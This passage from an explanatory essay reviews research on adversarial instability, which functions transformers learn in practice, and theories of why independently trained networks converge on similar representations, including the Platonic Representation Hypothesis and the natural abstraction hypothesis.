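A trained classifier can be right about a photograph and wrong about a copy with changes too small to see. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, proved that for some classification problems this is unavoidable with a fixed architecture. Take any architecture of ReLU networks and any limit on the size of the changes, however small. They show that there are data distributions for which, given enough examples, all of the following hold with high probability:

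- Some network with this architecture minimizes the training loss and classifies every training and validation example correctly.
- For every network with this architecture, there are examples that it gets wrong after a change within the limit. The change affects at most two of the input's coordinates.
- A network with a different architecture classifies all the examples correctly and remains correct under sufficiently small changes.

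Bastounis and colleagues summarize this by saying that stable and accurate networks exist but deep learning does not find them. The reason is that standard training fixes the architecture in advance, whereas the size of the stable network has to depend on the dataset. A weakness of gradient descent is not the cause, since the second point applies to every setting of the weights. The theorem is thus partly about capacity, because the fixed architecture does not include the stable network that a universal family contains.

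Two features limit the theorem's practical significance. First, the necessary number of examples grows with the product of the layer widths. This number is about a million times an unspecified constant for two hidden layers of 100 units, and about 10⁴⁵ times that constant for ten hidden layers of 1,000 units. The theorem may not explain the well-documented instability of large trained networks. Second, the guarantee for the stable network is weak, because the changes it covers shrink with the fourth power of the number of examples. Ten times as many examples make them 10,000 times smaller.

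Bastounis and colleagues proved that, for some standard training problems, a network with nearly the lowest possible loss exists, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute such a network with probability above 1/2.

### What transformers can express and what they learn

These theorems describe worst cases. In experiments, large networks trained by gradient descent find good solutions for many tasks, but they also fail on some simple ones.

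Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of training. They trained a four-layer transformer on each of 19 tasks, with inputs of up to 256 elements and up to 65,536 examples, and repeated each run with five seeds. A task counted as learned if at least one run got above 90% chance-corrected accuracy at the largest size. One of the theories, which compares transformers with circuits that have a fixed number of layers and can count, classifies every task below as easy.

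| Task | What the network must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Decide whether most bits are 1 | Learned |
| Index | Return the item at a given position | Learned |
| Bounded brackets | Track nested brackets up to four deep | Learned |
| Unbounded brackets | Track nested brackets of any depth | Learned only up to size 64 |
| One-hop lookup | Find an earlier copy of a symbol and return what followed it | Learned |
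| Two-hop lookup | Do this twice in a row | Learned only at size 8 |
| Edge existence | Decide whether a graph contains a given edge | Not learned |
| Parity | Decide whether the number of ones is odd | Not learned |

This theory classifies 17 of the 19 tasks as easy, and the transformers learned 8 of those 17. They learned neither of the two tasks it classifies as hard. Altabaa and colleagues found that, across the theories, predictions of difficulty were much more reliable than predictions of ease. A prediction of ease often rests on weights a researcher worked out by hand, and training may not find them.

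A theory can correctly predict that a network will fail but give the wrong reason. Several of the theories classify parity as hard because they imply that transformers cannot express it. But with 65,536 examples of 8-bit parity, the networks got only 50% to 59% of the training examples right, which suggests that training had failed to fit the data. The networks did learn parities over a few fixed positions, although at most one run in 25 succeeded for inputs of 64 bits or more. This fits the gradient bound, which depends on the number of possible targets. There are 41,664 ways to choose three positions out of 64, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets of any size. The edge task also became learnable when the training signal covered every edge instead of only the final answer.

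The same transformer architecture can fail to learn multiplication with one training method and succeed with another. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two-layer transformers to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. Standard training on the factors and their product gave an accuracy below 1%, and a 12-layer network did no better. They also trained the two-layer architecture on examples that included the intermediate steps of the calculation, gradually removing those steps until only the factors and the product remained. This network reached 100% accuracy.

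The network that failed had learned the digits at both ends of the product but not the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits. When Bai and colleagues added a term to the loss that trained the network to predict a running sum, it also reached perfect accuracy, without the written steps. In its last hidden layer, the network trained on written steps that were gradually removed placed the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, while the failed network showed no obvious pattern.

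A different architecture can make the same function much easier to learn. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a neural cellular automaton, a network that applies one small local rule at every position. The network learned multiplication with 321 parameters and made no errors on numbers 683 times as long as those in its training data.

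Some theories of expressivity nevertheless predict well what networks learn. C-RASP is a simple programming language based on counting, whose programs can all be translated into transformer weights. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), C-RASP very closely characterizes the tasks on which transformers generalize to inputs longer than those in training. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, its predictions matched 13 of 16 results on longer inputs, more than those of any other theory. One of its errors was on one-hop lookup, which C-RASP cannot express but some of the transformers learned and extended to longer inputs.

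Other theorems connect expressivity with learning, but they use idealized learners. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) cites a theorem that the learner generalizes to any length exactly when a certain idealized transformer can express the function. Altabaa and colleagues explain that the learner in this line of work selects the least complex transformer that fits all inputs up to a given length. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) instead considers a learner that draws random weights until the network fits every training example. If a short C-RASP program computes the target, the number of examples this learner needs grows in proportion to the network's depth times its width. The result limits the number of examples but not the number of random draws, which could be exponential in the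 number of weights that have to be right.

Large language models are a more complicated case because their training data cover far more than one task. Altabaa and colleagues tested five such models. Without intermediate reasoning, all five failed on long majority and index problems, which the small transformers had learned. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the task settings up to size 128. So neither a model's architecture nor its size is enough to predict which functions it will compute.

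### Why the theorem does not predict failure

The lack of a guarantee that training will succeed is not evidence that it will fail. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They correctly answer opponents who cite universal approximation by pointing out that the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, which leaves open whether gradient-based training on finite data will ever find them. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that a machine can learn intelligent behaviour because some network could represent it, but it does not show that a machine cannot learn such behaviour. The theorem applies equally to the multiplication network that reached 100% and the one that stayed below 1%, so it cannot be used to predict whether training will succeed.

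Their case for impossibility therefore has to rest on its other premises, mainly that human behaviour and its environment keep changing in ways that make past data an inadequate sample of the future. Universal approximation neither supports nor refutes that claim about the world.

Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the test scores of language models, partly because the test questions may have been in the training data. This objection is weaker when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. Halverson reports that by early 2026 language models had solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had no solution in the literature. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Training had found weights that made these results possible, although no approximation theorem guaranteed that training would find them.

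## The case that flexible networks learn alike

Two groups of researchers have argued that large networks should learn similar representations because they are flexible. Van Rossem and Saxe model training as if it could adjust a network's encoder and decoder freely, whatever the architecture. Huh and colleagues propose that larger networks are more likely to reach the same optimum. Both arguments depend on assumptions that do not follow from universal approximation theorems.

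### A model of two nearby inputs

Van Rossem and Saxe wanted to explain why different architectures learn similar representations. For example, convolutional networks (which slide small filters across an image) and transformers align about equally well with human brain responses to photographs. They write that, according to universal approximation theorems, networks with enough parameters "can learn to approximate any arbitrary smooth function". This overstates the theorems, which do not cover learning, but it explains why van Rossem and Saxe treat the encoder and decoder as arbitrary smooth functions.

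The difficulty is that gradient descent changes the weights, and the effect of a weight change on the encoder depends on the architecture. Van Rossem and Saxe found no general way around this, so they considered only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with representations that are close together. Over short distances a smooth function is almost linear. One matrix for the encoder, D_h, and one for the decoder, D_y, then describe how the network treats the difference between the inputs:

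difference between representations: dh = D_h (x₂ − x₁)

difference between outputs: dy = D_y dh

The next step is to apply gradient descent to these matrices directly, as if training could adjust each of them freely:

rate of change of D_h = −(1/τ_h) × (slope of the loss with respect to D_h)

rate of change of D_y = −(1/τ_y) × (slope of the loss with respect to D_y)

The constants 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y are effective learning rates, and they are the only terms that depend on the architecture. Van Rossem and Saxe call this step their "main modelling assumption" and point out that the matrices of a real network need not change in this way.

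If the two representations move closer together or further apart without rotating, three numbers are enough to describe the process. They are the squared distance between the representations, ‖dh‖², the squared distance between the outputs, ‖dy‖², and

w = ‖dy‖² − dy · (y₂ − y₁)

where y₁ and y₂ are the wanted outputs. The equation for the representations is

rate of change of ‖dh‖² = −(1/τ_h) × ‖x₂ − x₁‖² × w

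If both inputs have the same target output, w equals ‖dy‖², which is positive until the network's outputs agree, so the representations move closer together. If the target outputs differ and the network's outputs differ in the right direction but by too little, w is negative and the representations move apart. The equations for ‖dy‖² and w are longer, but besides the same three numbers and the two constants, they involve only the distance between the inputs and the distance between the target outputs.

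Intuitively, if two inputs should produce the same output and the network already gets one of them right, training can correct the other in two ways. It can change what the decoder outputs for the second input's representation, or it can move that representation towards the first, where the decoder already gives the right answer. When the two representations start close together, this movement has a considerable effect, and the representations of inputs with the same output tend to merge.

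### Why the starting weights matter

The simplest case has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so the two matrices are single numbers, a slope a for the encoder and a slope b for the decoder. In van Rossem and Saxe's two-point experiments, the inputs were −1 and −0.5 and the target outputs were 0.6 and 1.6. The output should rise by 2 for each unit of input, so ab = 2. Infinitely many pairs of slopes satisfy this equation, and all give the same function.

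The starting values of a and b determine which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. The slope of the loss with respect to a is the error times b, and the slope with respect to b is the error times a. If the two learning rates are equal, a² − b² therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. Together with ab = 2, this value determines where training ends.

| Starting slopes (a, b) | Final slopes (a, b) | Final distance between representations |
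|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 1.41, 1.42 | 0.70 |
| 0.2, 0.1 | 1.42, 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.1, 3 | 0.65, 3.07 | 0.33 |
| 3, 0.1 | 3.07, 0.65 | 1.53 |

The two runs with small starting slopes end in almost the same place. In the other two, the distance between the representations differs by a factor of almost five, even though the function is the same. For a single unit this is only a change of scale, which many similarity measures ignore, but with several units the stretch can differ between directions, as it did between networks A and B.

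For small starting weights, the general theory predicts a final distance of

‖dh‖² ≈ √(τ_y/τ_h) × ‖x₂ − x₁‖ × ‖y₂ − y₁‖

This formula does not include the seed, and van Rossem and Saxe show that, in their model, the random variation in the final distance vanishes as the starting weights shrink. If the same constants apply to every pair of inputs, changing the architecture only multiplies all distances by a common factor. Each input would then have the same nearest neighbours in any two architectures trained on the same data.

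With large starting weights, the final distance depends instead on the inputs and the random start, and only a little on the target outputs. The representations begin far enough apart for the decoder to learn each output separately, so the encoder changes little. Van Rossem and Saxe's two regimes closely resemble the "rich" and "lazy" learning that other researchers had already distinguished. In rich learning the data shape the representation, while in lazy learning it stays close to its random start.

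### Tests on trained networks

Van Rossem and Saxe's default network had 20 fully connected layers of 500 units and used the leaky ReLU activation function, which multiplies negative totals by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. They trained it on the two points and tracked the three quantities at its middle layer. They then tried a convolutional network, one with connections that skip layers, a shallow one, a narrow one with 50 units per layer, and several other activation functions. After they fitted the two constants to each network, the theory matched all three curves quite well in every case.

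The quality of the fit depends on the form of the equations, not just on having two adjustable constants. When van Rossem and Saxe altered the equations in four ways, for example by removing a term or a minus sign, the fitting error for the default network rose from 0.92 to between 2.99 and 16.61. However, they also chose the scale of the starting weights separately for each architecture, to put each network in the regime where the data shape the representation. Most of the values were close to 1, but the network with skip connections had a scale of 0.1. Since transformers normally have skip connections, it would be useful to know how well the theory works for them at ordinary scales.

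The XOR task, which is the parity of two bits, tests the predicted representations more directly. The correct output is 0 for the inputs 00 and 11, and 1 for 01 and 10. The theory predicts that the two inputs in each pair will end up with the same representation if the starting weights are small, and keep different representations if they are large. The 20-layer network matched both predictions, with the constants carried over from the earlier experiment. But a two-layer network, which has a single hidden layer, merged only one of the pairs when its starting weights were small.

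Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this failure to the smaller network's limited expressivity, and a short calculation supports them. The encoder here is a single layer, and a leaky ReLU unit gives two inputs the same value only if their weighted sums are equal. For a unit with weights w₁ and w₂, merging 00 with 11 requires w₁ + w₂ = 0, and merging 01 with 10 requires w₁ = w₂. Both equations hold only if both weights are zero, which would merge all four inputs. The two-layer network therefore could not have merged both pairs and still computed XOR.

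Yet the classical universal approximation theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, and this network had 500 units, far more than XOR requires. Van Rossem and Saxe's theory needs an encoder that is flexible by itself, and a network can be flexible as a whole without having one.

Van Rossem and Saxe also trained a five-layer network on small images of a blurred blob, with an extra input that selected whether the network should output the blob's horizontal or vertical position. With small starting weights, the irrelevant position disappeared from the representation. With large ones, both positions remained. Other researchers had found the same two patterns in a two-layer ReLU network. When van Rossem and Saxe made the small starting weights even smaller, the representations for the two tasks collapsed from separate lines onto a single line. In this experiment, the scale of the starting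 weights had a larger effect than the architecture.

The largest test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a four-layer network 50 times with different seeds and, for each pair among 100 images, averaged the distance between the two representations across runs. These averages correlated with the theory's predictions at 0.703, or 0.512 without pairs that show the same digit. Because the theory treats each pair separately, it can predict impossible combinations, such as A close to B and B close to C but A far from C. Van Rossem and Saxe reduced this problem with an adjustment they call somewhat arbitrary.

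The correlation of 0.703 compares a theory with an average across runs, so it does not measure how similar the networks were to one another. Averaging removes the differences between runs, and individual networks could have differed considerably and still produced this correlation.

Van Rossem and Saxe acknowledge several limits to their theory. It is accurate only in the later layers, where the representations start close enough together for the linear approximation to hold. It also fits training curves poorly when the network learns with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, although it still predicts the final representations well. They see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets, and it omits the ways in which particular architectures bias networks towards particular representations. They conclude that gradient descent itself may account for some of the structure that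 researchers usually attribute to the architecture.

Van Rossem and Saxe's follow-up, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), applies the same approach to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal vector after each. It also describes the role of universal approximation more carefully. A real network may not train like a freely adjustable smooth function, but the theorems show that a flexible network can at least represent such functions.

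The task was again parity, which is easier for a recurrent network because it only has to track whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. With enough training data and small enough starting weights, networks trained on short sequences learned a solution that works for any length, and van Rossem and Saxe tested one on sequences of up to 10,000 bits. During training, sequences that required the same outputs for any bits that followed began to share an internal vector. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition.

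However, many other pairs that could have merged did not. Parity needs only two internal states, but the trained network kept many more. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that different animals may likewise learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm. They also looked for merging in a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction. They found no clear sign of it in the hidden layer, but the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, showed a similar pattern.

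### The Capacity Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' Capacity Hypothesis is that bigger models are more likely than smaller ones to converge to a shared representation. They support it with a simplified picture rather than a detailed model of training. In this picture, each architecture covers some region of a space of functions. If the optimum lies outside the regions of two small networks, each will converge to the best function in its own region, and these two functions may be far apart. Larger regions are more likely to contain the optimum, so two large networks can both reach it. This requires enough data and good optimization. If the networks have different training objectives, much the same functions must also be best for all of those objectives.

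Universal approximation supports part of this picture, because a large enough network can come close to the optimum if the optimum is a continuous function. But Huh and colleagues' argument depends on its opening assumption that there is "a globally optimal representation".

The argument requires both that an optimum exists and that all the best representations are alike. If one encoder is optimal, so is any transformed version of it that a decoder can undo. Large networks therefore have no single optimum to share unless training or an extra term in the loss selects one of these solutions.

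More capacity can make agreement less likely. Suppose a network consists of two separate copies of the one-unit network above, each with its own input and output and a target slope of 2, and no slope can exceed 1 in size. In the best solution, all four slopes have size 1, so every run that finds it learns the same representation up to a reflection. If the limit is raised to 3, each encoder slope can have any size from 2/3 to 3 and still allow a perfect fit, so two runs can compute the right function while stretching the two directions differently.

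Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks can learn the same mapping on the training data and still have different internal representations, and that larger networks can fit the same data in more ways. They therefore add a separate hypothesis that training favours simple solutions, especially in larger networks. If there are many optima, the Capacity Hypothesis depends on a preference of this kind.

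Larger networks could also learn alike for a reason unrelated to approximation. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) describes a limit in which layers become infinitely wide while still learning from the data. Each entry of the similarity matrix, divided by the number of units, is an average over those units. In the limit, the units behave like independent draws from one distribution, so this average approaches a fixed value, just as the average of many dice rolls approaches 3.5. The similarity matrix then no longer depends on the seed. This result assumes the same architecture, data and training procedure, but it would hold even if the network approximated its target badly.

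Experiments give the Capacity Hypothesis some support. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), wider networks trained on synthetic data had more similar representations, and the differences between runs varied less. But two image classifiers with nearly equal test losses (1.18 and 1.19) had very dissimilar representations. Gröger and colleagues also showed that some similarity scores rise with width even when the representations are unrelated, so tests with larger models need care.

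### From approximation to similar representations

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* argues almost directly from large capacity to similar representations. It considers a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. With more data, the probability concentrates on the weights that best approximate the true distribution. For models with large capacity, the paper argues, this concentration "forces them to learn the same underlying function, resulting in aligned representations".

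Written out in full, an inference of this kind has four premises:

1. Each network can approximate the target function.
2. Training finds such an approximation.
3. The networks are aiming at the same target function.
4. Networks that compute the same function have similar representations.

If all four premises are true, independently trained networks will have similar representations. Universal approximation theorems establish only the first, and only for networks that are large enough for the target. The second is often reasonable in practice, but it fails for the parity and multiplication networks that had enough capacity and still did not learn.

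The third premise is plausible for two networks trained on the same labelled photographs, though they may still treat new photographs differently. It cannot be literally true of an image network and a language network, because they take different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues suggest that those two might align because photographs and text describe the same world. They do not expect all systems to converge. One that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

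The fourth premise is the least secure. In the Bayesian argument, the data favour one setting of the weights over another only if the two give different outputs. More data therefore cannot separate two settings that compute the same function with different representations, and any preference between them has to come from the probabilities assigned at the start. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations.

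Saxe's work with van Rossem is consistent with this result because it does not use the fourth premise. The equations of the two-point model are the same as those of a two-layer linear network with a bias and a separate learning rate for each layer. The function such a network computes does not determine its representation. Van Rossem and Saxe get a definite representation by adding an assumption about how training changes the encoder and decoder. They also assume small starting weights, which makes the representation independent of the seed.

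Neither assumption follows from universal approximation. Even if a network can represent every smooth encoder, training may favour some encoders and rarely reach others. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement independently trained models reliably reach. Under van Rossem and Saxe's own theory, two copies of a flexible network could learn the same function from the same data but end up with different representations only because one started with larger weights.

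## The case that a shared world produces shared representations

Photographs, captions and sound recordings all come from the same world, so networks that learn enough about that world might develop similar representations whatever they trained on. This is Huh and colleagues' main explanation for convergence, with expressive power as a secondary factor. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall, and the shadows correspond to the training data.

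In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks have roughly the same internal representations. The hypothesis is also that this shared representation reflects the statistics of the events that produced the data. The scenario could be true and the hypothesis false if, for example, all networks learned the same distortion.

### Many tasks and simple solutions

Huh and colleagues' Multitask Scaling Hypothesis is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Each task limits what information a representation can discard. A representation that works for ten tasks also works for any three of them, so adding tasks can only shrink the set of representations that work.

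The four photographs from the earlier example (cat, dog, car and truck) show how quickly this can happen. If we consider only which photographs share a representation, there are 15 ways to group them. A network that has to distinguish animals from vehicles can use only four of these groupings, because it can merge the cat with the dog, the car with the truck, both pairs or neither. If it must also distinguish photographs taken by day (the cat and the car) from those taken at night (the dog and the truck), the only grouping that works is the one that keeps all four apart.

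Large models face far more tasks than this. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet involves grammar, arithmetic, geography and much else. Huh and colleagues argue that few representations can satisfy all these demands.

But the argument restricts the information in a representation much more than its geometry. Networks A and B in the earlier example both keep the four photographs apart, and a weighted sum can perform either task in both networks. Yet no photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both. Adding more tasks would not rule out network B, because its decoder can undo the stretch.

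Something else must determine the geometry, and Huh and colleagues propose a bias toward simple solutions (their Simplicity Bias Hypothesis), on which the Capacity Hypothesis also depends. Weight decay is one source of this bias. In the one-unit network whose slopes must satisfy ab = 2, the penalty a² + b² is smallest when both slopes have size √2, so only one solution remains, apart from the sign. Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that networks tend toward simple solutions even without an explicit penalty.

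This argument works best for networks with the same architecture. A function that needs only small weights in a convolutional network may need large ones in a transformer, so two architectures that both prefer simple solutions could still prefer different ones. Huh and colleagues suggest that the target itself may be simple, since scientists think the fundamental laws of nature are simple. But simple laws of physics don't guarantee simple descriptions of things like chairs and jokes, which are more common in the training data than particles are.

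### A world where the representations must match

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which one kind of training fixes the geometry completely. This world is a sequence of discrete events drawn from a probability distribution. An observation turns each event into a record, such as a picture or a word. Observations are one-to-one, so an event always gives the same record and different events give different records.

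The networks are contrastive learners, which train on pairs of records. A positive pair comes from two events that happened close together in time, while a negative pair combines two records drawn independently. The network maps records a and b to representations f(a) and f(b), often called embeddings, and uses their inner product as a score. This score is the network's estimate of the natural logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive.

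Let P(a, b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, and P(a) the overall frequency of a. If a fraction p of the training pairs are positive, then whenever the network sees a and b, the true odds that they form a positive pair are

p P(a, b) / [(1 − p) P(a) P(b)]

The loss is lowest when the network's odds match the true odds for every pair. Taking logarithms gives

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)]

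The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance, zero if they are independent, and negative if they occur together less often than chance. The second term is the same for all pairs, so the best possible network has a similarity matrix equal to the PMI matrix plus a constant.

One-to-one observations only relabel the events, so they do not change how often two events occur together. An image network and a word network therefore have the same target PMI matrix. Their additive constants may differ, but these cancel out of the squared distance K(i, i) + K(j, j) − 2K(i, j), so the two networks' representations match up to rotation, reflection and shift.

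Suppose the only two events are clear weather and rain, which are equally likely. Of the positive pairs, 40% are clear–clear, 40% are rain–rain, 10% are clear–rain, and 10% are rain–clear.

| Pair | P(a, b) | P(a) P(b) | PMI | PMI + 0.223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, clear | 0.4 | 0.25 | log 1.6 = 0.470 | 0.693 |
| Rain, rain | 0.4 | 0.25 | log 1.6 = 0.470 | 0.693 |
| Clear, rain | 0.1 | 0.25 | log 0.4 = −0.916 | −0.693 |

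The embeddings +0.833 for clear weather and −0.833 for rain give the values in the last column, since 0.833² = 0.693. The calculation doesn't use the type of record, so the result is the same for images and words.

The constant 0.223 is log(5/4), so this solution corresponds to training with five positive pairs for every four negative ones. With equal numbers of each, the constant would be 0, and no embeddings would fit. Both vectors would need a squared length of 0.470 and an inner product of −0.916, but the inner product of two vectors of that length cannot be lower than −0.470. Another common form of contrastive training avoids this problem by having the network pick a record's true partner from several candidates. Adding the same number to every score does not affect the choice, so training can reach any constant that works.

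Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if different events occur together no more often than chance, the shortfall from chance is roughly similar for every pair, and each event occurs with itself often enough. Thunder and lightning violate the first condition, although suitable embeddings may still exist for them.

This derivation does not need the least secure premise of the argument from large capacity, that networks with the same function have similar representations. A contrastive learner's output is itself an inner product of two representations, so the right outputs determine every distance. Universal approximation helps only by making it plausible that a large network can compute the required embeddings. The result still needs unlimited data and perfect training, and it covers only the layer whose inner products the loss uses. It does not cover image classifiers or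 language models that predict the next word, because they apply a separate decoder to their representations. *Position*, a 2025 paper on self-supervised learning (training without human labels), argues that Platonic convergence can emerge from such training but that current theory cannot explain why these methods work in practice.

Huh and colleagues tried the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs, computed each pair's PMI, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with a high PMI lay close together. They made a second arrangement from the distances between a language model's embeddings of 20 colour words. After rotation and rescaling, both arrangements looked roughly like a standard map of human colour perception. With so few colours and a comparison by eye, this is more an illustration than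 a test, but it does show that photographs and text can give similar results without being paired.

### When observations lose information

The derivation fails if one kind of record leaves something out. Suppose each moment in the example is also either day or night, independently of the weather. Light changes less often than weather, so 90% of positive pairs have the same light and 80% have the same weather. Photographs show both, while the captions mention only the weather. If both networks reach their optimum, the distances are as follows.

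| Difference between two moments | Distance between photographs | Distance between captions |
|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Light only | 2.10 | 0 |
| Both | 2.68 | 1.67 |

For the image network, the nearest neighbour of a clear day is a rainy day. For the caption network, it is a clear night, which has the same caption. The same happens for the other three moments, so with k = 1 the mKNN of the two networks is 0, where chance would give 1/3. Larger networks and more data would not help, because each network already has the best representation for its own records. Captions that also mentioned the time of day would restore the match completely.

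Huh and colleagues doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two networks align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each network's capacity.

They tested part of this by having a language model shorten detailed image captions to various lengths. The longer captions gave representations that aligned better with those of vision models. The weaker hypothesis predicts this, but longer captions also give a language model more tokens to average over, so the added information may not be the only cause.

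### Natural abstractions

The researcher John Wentworth has proposed a broader version of the same idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that many kinds of mind, including people and AI systems, will use roughly the same abstractions. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that discards most of its details. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 critique, describes such summaries as relatively low-dimensional and useful for prediction.

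In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan explain the reasoning with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise quickly drowns out any effect a hair could have on the mouse. An animal with quite different goals could ignore the hairs for the same reason. If only a little information about a system matters at a distance, different minds should tend to pick out the same information.

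Wentworth proposes a mathematical account in which natural abstractions depend on redundant information, which can be recovered from many different parts of a system. For example, one can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it. The exact velocity of one atom is not redundant, because it cannot be recovered from distant parts of the gear.

Erik and colleagues separate this proposal from the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions, which they call the Universality Hypothesis and which is unrelated to universal approximation. They divide that hypothesis into several claims. One is that most minds draw on the same small pool of information. Another is that this pool contains fairly distinct concepts, such as a gear's speed and its temperature, and that few minds use arbitrary mixtures of the two. A third is that a general-purpose mind can learn any of these concepts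 when it needs to, just as someone who has never seen snow can learn what it is from a few examples.

The hypothesis matters to alignment researchers, who try to ensure that AI systems do what people want. If AI systems have simple internal counterparts of human concepts, it should be easier to find out which concepts a system is using. In the best case, human values would be natural abstractions, and much of the alignment problem would reduce to directing a system towards a concept it already had. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may need to put more effort into making AI systems use human concepts at all.

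### The theorems and their gaps

Wentworth's best-known result is the telephone theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. It concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the first variable can never increase along the chain, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along, any information that remains passes from one variable to the next almost perfectly.

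A world's correlation with its starting state often fades away over time. If the weather in the two-event world depends only on the weather at the previous moment, its correlation with the starting weather falls from 0.6 after one step to about 0.006 after ten. The total energy of an isolated physical system, however, stays constant.

Erik and colleagues wrote out a full proof of the theorem but found large gaps between the mathematics and the hypothesis. No theorem showed that different minds would learn the same abstractions, that abstractions are distinct from one another, or that the surviving information is small enough to serve as a summary. Wentworth had described this last claim as "basically proven". In his reply, he agreed that he had been overexcited and had overstated the claim.

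Another gap is that sharing information does not guarantee sharing representations. Erik and colleagues give the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, as in cryptography. Its output contains all the information in its input, yet someone who has only the output cannot use that information. Two minds could therefore share all their information and still be unable to understand each other's concepts. Similarly, networks can contain the same information in very different geometries. Wentworth agreed completely and said that this gap had become the main focus of his work.

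He also accepted that the theorems describe infinite limits, whereas useful concepts apply at limited distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. He added that the finite case was harder than he expected.

The two sides disagreed more about how to divide a system into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a room. A description using their two positions contains redundant information, because either position shows which side they are on. A physicist could equally well describe them by their centre of mass and separation, which removes the redundancy because only the centre of mass shows the side. Wentworth answered that physical causes act locally, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. Jenner was unconvinced, since physicists often use the centre of mass even for large numbers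 of particles.

Jenner and colleagues also worried that more than three years of work had produced no major experiments, even though Wentworth considered the hypothesis mainly empirical. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right answer quickly, which did not require evidence that would convince others. That may be a sensible way to do early research, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe the hypothesis. Jenner still stood by the criticisms in hindsight. Another reviewer added that a claim about what all minds learn needs to engage with learning theory, including how much data and computation it takes to learn an abstraction.

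### Shared data and shared pressures

Similar representations could also result from similarities between the learners and their data. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, compares this with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast and efficiently, although their ancestors were very different. But the shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses, which have no spine, hunt in the same water but look very different from sharks.

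On this view, learners find the same abstractions when they face similar data and similar pressures. Some pressures are almost universal. Computation uses energy, so every mind benefits from compression. For example, treating an apple as one object with a position and a velocity replaces roughly 10²⁵ separate quantities with a handful. According to the post, aliens should therefore have arithmetic and the concept of a solid object, but they should share concepts such as money or promises only if they study people or learn from human data.

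The main example is an experiment by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about most photographs, but adding barely visible noise to a picture of an apple can make it classify the picture as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained networks on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to agree. These networks were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and made the white of the cloud look like snow. The ordinary classifiers had learned from a similar world, but their concepts matched human ones only on ordinary images. The match extended to altered images only after the design of the network changed.

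One commenter objected that the important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, apply to practically every learner, so convergent and natural abstractions would differ little. The classifiers are evidence against this, because good predictions on ordinary photographs were not enough to give them human-like concepts. At least one less universal condition was also necessary.

The difference between the two hypotheses matters for alignment because an AI system might share people's concept of goodness in all everyday cases but diverge from it under strong optimization, as the ordinary classifiers did with apples. That danger should be smaller if the concept is natural in Wentworth's sense.

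Comparisons between current models are poor evidence about which hypothesis is right, because the models' training data have more in common than the world they describe. People decide what to photograph and what to write about, and they design cameras around human eyesight. A picture of a birthday cake and a story about one both reflect what people care about. Huh and colleagues add that models could also become more alike because researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and because most of these systems run on similar hardware. A better test would compare networks trained on records of the same world that people did not select, or on data from senses that people do not have.

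### Relations between data points and claims about reality

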